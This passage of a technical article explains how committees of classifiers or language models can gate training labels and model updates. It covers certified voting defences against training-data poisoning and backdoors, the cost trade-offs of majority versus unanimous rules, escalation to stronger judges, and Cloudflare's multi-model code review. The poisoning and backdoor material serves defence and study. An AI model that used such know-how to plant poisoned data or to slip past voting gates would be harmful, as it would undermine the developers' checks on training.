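$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c'\neq c}\big(n_{c'} + t_{c'}\big)}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

where $t_{c'}$ is 1 if class $c'$ would win a tie against $c$ and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down.

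Suppose 50 classifiers, each trained on a separate slice of the data, judge an email, and 32 vote "phishing" and 18 "genuine". If "phishing" wins ties, the result can withstand seven emails added to the training data, which could at worst bring the vote to 25 each. If "genuine" wins ties, it can withstand six. Altering a training email counts as two changes, since it removes one example and adds another, possibly in a different slice. The vote is therefore safe against only three altered emails under either tie rule.

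The argument also works in reverse. A developer whose training data may contain up to seven planted emails can conclude that the same classifiers trained on clean data would still have voted "phishing". The argument also applies to a gate that accepts an update once it has enough approvals. If an update needs 30 approvals and gets 37, it would still have passed if up to seven planted examples had been removed from the training data.

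The classifiers don't have to be accurate or make independent errors. However, training has to be exactly repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each slice and fix the random seeds. The table shows their results for handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs. The last column gives the number of added or deleted examples at which half of the test images are still guaranteed to be classified correctly.

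| Data | Slices | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

More slices allow a larger lead but, as with PATE's teachers, give each classifier less data to learn from. With 3,000 slices, each digit classifier trains on about 20 images, which is enough for a useful vote. Photographs are harder to classify, and for them extra slices reduce both accuracy and protection. The best result on CIFAR-10 tolerates nine changes in a training set of 50,000 images.

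The method does much better if the attacker can change only the labels. Every classifier can then learn from all the images without their labels, and only the labels have to be kept in separate slices. With 1,000 slices, this version reached 89.0 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and tolerated 392 changed labels. It could suit a data set of real emails with doubtful pseudo-labels, if nobody has tampered with the emails.

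*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee also covers backdoors, if the attacker needs poisoned training data to make them work. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) refined the method. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if accurate prediction takes at least $n$ examples, the number of poisoned examples that a training set of $N$ can tolerate grows only in proportion to $N/n$. If the conjecture is right, splitting the data already comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection, as long as the classifiers learn from as few examples as possible. Better protection for photographs would then have to come mainly from classifiers that need less data, rather than from a better voting method.

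As with PATE, the guarantee holds even if most of the classifiers share an error and the result is wrong. The proof fails if one training example can affect several members, so it doesn't cover ordinary committees of language models, where a single poisoned web page could influence every vote.

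## What agreement costs in computation, delay and lost improvements

Levine and Feizi had to train and run between 50 and 3,000 classifiers to get their guarantees. Even a committee of three models multiplies the computation required, delays updates, and rejects some that would have helped.

### Stopping once the outcome is certain

A gate with $n$ members needs up to $n$ evaluations, or calls, for each update. Under unanimity it can often manage with fewer, because the first rejection settles the matter. If the members vote one after another and each approves with probability $p$, the second votes only if the first approves, the third only if both do, and so on. The average number of calls is

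$$1 + p + p^2 + \dots + p^{n-1} = \frac{1-p^n}{1-p}.$$

When approval must be unanimous and members vote one at a time, voting can stop at the first rejection. With three members who each approve 95 percent of good updates and 20 percent of bad ones, a good update then takes 2.85 calls on average and a bad one 1.24. Voting can also stop early under other rules, as soon as the remaining votes can't change the result.

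| Approvals needed | Calls for a good update | Calls for a bad update | Average, 10% bad | Average, 90% bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 2.10 | 2.32 | 2.12 | 2.30 |
| 3 of 3 | 2.85 | 1.24 | 2.69 | 1.40 |
| 7 of 9 | 7.35 | 3.75 | 6.99 | 4.11 |
| 9 of 9 | 7.40 | 1.25 | 6.78 | 1.86 |

Unanimity is therefore cheap when most proposals are bad. When most are good, a majority rule needs fewer calls.

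If some members cost more per call than others, the order of voting affects the cost of checking an update. Suppose one member costs 1 cent per call and two cost 10 cents each. Under unanimity, voting can stop at the first rejection, so checking a bad update costs 3.4 cents on average if the cheap member votes first and 12 cents if it votes last. The order makes little difference for good updates, because nearly all the members have to vote.

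Voting in sequence uses fewer calls but takes longer. If each call takes a minute, a unanimous verdict on a good update takes almost three minutes, compared with one minute if all three members vote at once. The delay hardly matters for training labels, since the gate can check thousands of them at the same time. It matters more in reinforcement learning, where the next policy step can't begin until the scores are ready.

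A compromise is to query some models at the same time and the rest one by one. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *EMS*, had nine language models from seven companies answer questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. The first five answered in parallel, and the others followed singly until the runner-up answer could no longer draw level with the leader. For example, voting stops at 5 votes to 2 with two models left. This took an average of 5.84 models per question and used 44 percent fewer tokens than asking all nine, with the same average accuracy of 87.0 percent. The best single model reached 84.8 percent, so the shortened vote used about nine times as many tokens to gain 2.2 points.

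### Stopping when the outcome is probable

Larger savings are possible if the gate's decision may occasionally differ from the full committee's. *COMET* (2011) describes such a rule for very large groups of classifiers, most of which agree on easy cases. *Optimal Sequential Testing for Binary Ensemble Classifiers* (Kalman and Moscovich, 2026) derives the best possible stopping rules for majority votes.

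Their example is a committee of 101 decision trees, simple classifiers that ask a series of yes-or-no questions. If the trees vote in random order and 19 of the first 20 vote yes, the final majority is almost certainly yes. If the full committee had at most 50 yes votes, the chance of finding 19 or more among the first 20 would be at most about two in a million. This calculation works even if the trees make the same mistakes, because it predicts only what the full committee would decide, not whether that decision is right.

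On most of the data sets tested, the method ran a quarter of the trees or fewer and disagreed with the full vote 0.1 percent of the time. A strict gate may have an even lower error rate than that. If one proposed update in ten is bad and every disagreement lets a bad one through, a disagreement rate of 0.1 percent would raise the share of bad updates accepted by one percentage point. This would be a large increase for the seven-out-of-nine rule, which accepts about 0.03 percent of them.

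Stopping early reduces the cost of running the members but not the cost of training them. Suppose a developer trains three specialized judges at $10,000 each, and each call costs 1 cent. At 2.69 calls per update, the total cost of running the judges reaches the $30,000 spent on training after about 1.1 million updates.

Using existing models removes the need to train new ones. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had four large models from different developers solve problems independently and took the most common answer. On a set of mathematics problems, the vote did as well as the best of four verifiers that other researchers had specially trained to judge mathematics, and it did better than all four on graduate-level science questions.

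### When losing good updates is worth it

Whether a stricter rule pays depends on how much each kind of error costs. Let $C_A$ be the cost of accepting a bad update and $C_R$ the cost of rejecting a good one. If a share $\pi$ of proposals is bad, the expected loss per proposal is

$$L = \pi\, C_A\, A_{m,n}(b) + (1-\pi)\, C_R\,\big[1 - A_{m,n}(a)\big],$$

where $A_{m,n}$ gives the committee's acceptance rates, as before. Moving from a majority of three to unanimity lowers the false acceptance rate by 9.6 percentage points and raises the false rejection rate by about 13.5. If 10 percent of proposals are bad, unanimity has the lower expected loss only if

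$$\frac{C_A}{C_R} > \frac{0.9 \times 0.1354}{0.1 \times 0.096} \approx 12.7.$$

If 10 percent of proposals are bad, unanimity is therefore better than a majority vote only when a bad update does more than about 13 times as much harm as a good one does good. If only 1 percent are bad, the ratio must be about 140. If 90 percent are bad, unanimity is better even when a bad update does only a sixth as much harm as losing a good one. Shared errors weaken the case for unanimity. If every member wrongly accepts the same 5 percent of bad updates, the break-even ratio at 10 percent bad rises from 12.7 to about 20, because unanimity blocks fewer of the bad updates that a majority would accept.

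Adding members can reduce the losses from both accepted bad updates and rejected good ones, but it requires more calls. Suppose accepting a bad update does 20 times as much damage as rejecting a good one, and a good update is worth one unit. Over 1,000 proposals, 100 of them bad, requiring a majority of three members loses about 214 units, requiring all three loses 144, and requiring seven of nine loses 8. The nine-member gate makes about 4,300 more calls than the unanimous three-member gate, so it is worthwhile if a call costs less than 3 percent of a unit. These figures assume that the members err independently.

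Liu's four models show the same trade-off with real errors. On 674 olympiad problems, all four gave the same answer 53.4 percent of the time, and 92.5 percent of those answers were right. At least three agreed 71.8 percent of the time, and 88.8 percent of those answers were right. Requiring all four to agree rather than three would therefore have excluded about 27 wrong answers and 97 right ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least 3.6 times as much harm as a right one does good. On an easier set of 500 problems, it would have excluded about five wrong answers and 41 right ones, so a wrong answer would have to do around 8 times as much harm as a right one does good.

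How much a lost update matters varies widely. If a company has a million emails, leaving out one correct label makes almost no difference. Rejecting an improvement to the whole system may delay every later improvement that builds on it. Losses also add up when the rejected updates have something in common, as when CMFL's similarity rule slowed learning by excluding clients with unusual data.

### Correct minorities

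In 95 percent of the cases where a good update is blocked because all three models must agree, only one model rejected it. A majority rule lets a faulty update through when one model detects the fault but the other two vote to accept the update.

Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, measured how often a majority vote discards a correct answer. Three open models each answered 150 competition problems 16 times, and the majority answer was right 78.4 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the correct answer was among the 16 in 43 percent of cases. In the other 57 percent, no method of choosing among the answers could have produced the correct one.

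The researchers then tried to correct the majority answer with a second vote. They collected eight more responses and replaced the majority answer only if at least $k$ of the eight agreed on a different one. When a more accurate model supplied the responses, requiring at least five to agree corrected 9.04 wrong answers per 100 cases, while requiring all eight to agree corrected only 0.52.

The best threshold $k$ depended on where the new evidence came from. When the original model wrote programs to compute the answer, raising $k$ from five to six cut right answers replaced by wrong ones from 0.67 per 100 to zero, while corrections fell only slightly, from 2.81 to 2.59. Asking the same model to reason again rarely changed anything.

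Ma and Zhang also compared each pair of models with the better model alone. Adding the weakest model's 16 responses to eight from a stronger model gave lower accuracy than a simple vote among the eight, whatever the threshold. Pairing the two stronger models gave no clear gain over the best model alone. A developer should therefore check that a committee is more accurate than its best member before running the others.

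Another way to recover correct minority answers is to examine the reasoning behind the votes. On one set of competition problems, the method in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) recovered 82 percent of the correct minority answers but kept only 92 percent of the correct majority answers. It therefore raises accuracy only if the minority is right at least once for every ten times the majority is right. On a set of school problems, where it recovered 65 percent and kept 97 percent, once for every 24 times is enough. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) trains a model to write a final solution after reading all the candidates, and warns that some earlier methods of this kind introduced more errors than they removed.

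### One member that blocks everything

A faulty member does far more damage under some rules than others. The table shows what happens if one member approves every update or if one rejects every update, perhaps because a software change broke its output.

| Approvals needed | One member always rejects: good / bad accepted | One member always approves: good / bad accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 0% / 0% | 90.3% / 4.0% |
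| 2 of 3 | 90.3% / 4.0% | 99.8% / 36.0% |
| 7 of 9 | 94.3% / 0.008% | 99.4% / 0.12% |

Under unanimity, one broken or hostile member stops all change. This failure is easy to notice because a healthy member, which rejects one proposal in eight in the example, has only about a 1 in 33,000 chance of rejecting any given run of five. A member that wrongly rejects only one kind of update is much harder to spot because its overall rejection rate may look normal.

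Committees that must talk until they agree can fail to do so even when no member is faulty. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), groups of language-model agents tried to settle on a common value within a limited number of rounds. They often failed even when every agent was honest, and larger groups did worse. When one to four disruptive agents were added to a group of eight honest ones, they seldom led the group to an invalid value but often prevented it from agreeing at all.

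*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) found that such groups fail even when fewer than a third of the members are faulty, a level at which agreement is possible according to classical theory. When every agent could communicate with every other, adding a conventional algorithm to filter the values they exchanged restored agreement. A gate can avoid the problem by collecting each model's vote once and counting the votes with an ordinary program.

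### Passing disputed cases to a better judge

When a committee is split on an update, a reliable person can review it so that it isn't rejected automatically. Most updates that three members approve by two votes to one are good, so the person needs an average of only 1.1 reviews to recover each good one. Reviewing updates that fail by two votes to one is a poorer use of the person's time. In the example with 1,000 proposals, 45 fail this way and only six of those are good, so recovering each good one takes seven reviews. Reviewing split votes doesn't catch the bad updates that all three members approve.

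The reviewer can also be a stronger model. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, built a chain of three judges, from the cheap Mistral-7B through GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The judges chose the better of two texts, and a verdict counted as right if it matched the preference of most human annotators. Each judge gave a verdict if it was confident enough and otherwise passed the case to the next judge. If GPT-4 wasn't confident enough either, the system abstained.

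To estimate its confidence, a judge answers the same question several times, each time after seeing a few examples of how a different annotator chose. Its confidence is high if these simulated annotators agree. The system then sets each judge's confidence threshold as follows:

1. Collect human preferences for about 500 comparisons.
2. Start with a very high threshold, so that only the judge's most confident verdicts count.
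3. Calculate an upper limit on how often such verdicts differ from human preferences, allowing for the small sample.
4. Lower the threshold until this limit would exceed the tolerated error rate $\alpha$.

For example, if people disagree with 10 of 200 confident verdicts, the observed error rate is 5 percent and the 90 percent upper limit is about 7.6 percent. This is good enough if the tolerated rate is 10 percent. With a probability of at least 90 percent over the choice of the sample, the finished system satisfies

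$$\Pr(\text{verdict matches human preference} \mid \text{system gives a verdict}) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

When GPT-4 judged every case in a set of real chatbot conversations, it agreed with people 77.8 percent of the time. With a target of 80 percent agreement, the chain judged 77.6 percent of cases and agreed with people on 80.2 percent of those, at about a fifth of the cost. A chain without GPT-4 also met the target, at an eighth of the cost, but judged only 68.3 percent of cases.

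Stricter targets left more cases undecided. The chain judged 63 percent of the conversations with a target of 85 percent, and 56 percent of the summaries with a target of 90 percent. GPT-4 supplied only 17.5 percent of the verdicts on the conversations, but it also processed every conversation on which the system abstained, so it ran on about 48 percent of all conversations. Simulating five annotators instead of one raised the share of cases judged by only 2.3 points and made the chain more than four times as expensive.

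People also found the undecided cases harder. On average, 81.5 percent of annotators agreed with the majority on them, compared with 90.2 percent on the cases the system judged. Some disputes have no clear right answer, so sending them to one person may not settle them. The guarantee also assumes new cases resemble the 500 in the sample. When Jung and colleagues set the thresholds on answers from one group of chatbots and tested them on answers from another, the system still met its targets more than 90 percent of the time.

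### Choosing what to label

Cases on which a committee of models disagrees can also be the most useful for training. *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) proposed asking a person to label the examples on which the committee is evenly split.

In their simplest case, a filter gives every message a score between 0 and 1, and messages above some unknown cutoff are phishing. Each label shows whether the cutoff lies above or below one score, so together the labels narrow the cutoff to an interval. Labeling a message whose score is outside the interval adds no information, because its label is already certain. Suppose each committee member is a cutoff drawn at random from the interval. If two members disagree about a message, its score must lie inside the interval and is often near the middle.

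The interval has to shrink to about 0.003 to bring the error rate down to 0.1 percent. Always asking about the exact midpoint would take nine labels. A committee of two typically takes about ten, while labelling messages at random takes over 600.

Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997), in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*, proved a general result for a committee of two. The algorithm draws two random rules that fit all the labels so far, asks for a label only if they disagree about the next example, and stops after a long run of agreement. Suppose each label supplies at least $g$ bits of information on average, and let $d$ be the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the possible rules are. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the algorithm reaches an error rate below $\varepsilon$ using fewer than

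$$\frac{10(d+1)}{g}\,\ln\frac{4m_0}{\delta}$$

labels, where $m_0$ is a limit on the number of unlabelled examples it examines. Apart from logarithmic factors, $m_0$ grows like $1/\varepsilon$, so the number of labels grows only like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Each tenfold reduction in the error rate adds a roughly constant number of labels, whereas with random labelling it takes about ten times as many. The constants are generous. In the guessing game, with $\delta$ = 5 percent, the theorem guarantees fewer than about 550 labels where ten are usually enough.

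The method saves human work by using more computation. The members disagree less often as they improve, so finding the next question takes longer. Seung and colleagues noted that this time is inversely proportional to the error rate. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, the committee in the guessing game has to examine about 1,000 messages for each one it sends to a person.

The proof also assumes that every label is correct and that some available rule fits all of them. With real emails, the members may keep disagreeing about ambiguous messages, and labeling more of these would do little to improve their predictions.

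### Code review at Cloudflare

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, uses several language models to review changes to its software before they take effect. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes up to seven specialist reviewers, covering areas such as security, performance, code quality and documentation. A coordinator, which runs on a stronger model, removes duplicates and false alarms from their findings and then decides:

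| Remaining findings | Decision |
|---|---|
| None, or trivial suggestions | Approve |
| Suggestions, or some warnings without risk to live systems | Approve with comments |
| Several warnings that together suggest a risk | Withdraw any earlier approval |
| Any critical problem, or a risk to live systems | Block the change |

The reviewers advise the coordinator, which can dismiss a finding after checking the code. They don't vote or have to agree. One critical finding can block a change, but only if the coordinator accepts it. A majority rule would make little sense because each reviewer looks for different problems. If six reviewers find nothing wrong with a program's documentation or speed, that is no evidence against a security fault that the seventh has found.

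Between 10 March and 9 April 2026, the system carried out 131,246 reviews of 48,095 proposed changes. A change went through 2.7 reviews on average, because engineers revise their code and resubmit it. The median review took 3 minutes 39 seconds and cost $0.98. The mean cost was $1.19, or about $3.25 per change and $156,000 for the month. The coordinator's models accounted for about half of the cost.

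Cloudflare saves money by matching the number of reviewers to the risk. A change of up to ten lines normally gets one general reviewer and a cheaper coordinator, and costs $0.20 on average. Large changes, and any that touch security-sensitive files, get the full set of reviewers for $1.68.

The company also made sure a broken reviewer can't stop all work. Most reviewers have five minutes to finish, and the whole group has 25 minutes. If a model's provider is overloaded, the system switches to an older model. A person can also force approval by writing "break glass" in a comment. Engineers did this 288 times, for 0.6 percent of changes.

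That low rate doesn't show how often the system blocks good code. An engineer may find it easier to alter correct code than to override the reviewer, and some overrides were probably for urgent repairs rather than to correct mistaken verdicts. Cloudflare doesn't report how many faults the reviewers missed, but it says they struggle with timing-dependent bugs and with changes that break other systems.

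Reimann's *How Cloudflare enforces engineering standards using AI* reports that engineers objected to waiting a few minutes and then having to fix the problems found and resubmit, even though they had often waited hours for a human reviewer before. Cloudflare responded by letting them run the reviewers on their own computers before submitting. It also moved some simple rules into conventional checking programs, which take milliseconds.

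Cloudflare's reviewer first applies a new engineering standard only as advice, and violations can hold up a change only after a separate decision to enforce the standard. The reviewer flagged roughly 230,000 violations over several months and withheld approval because of almost 16,000 of them. A developer could introduce a committee for training updates in the same way, by first recording its votes without acting on them and counting how many good updates it would have rejected.
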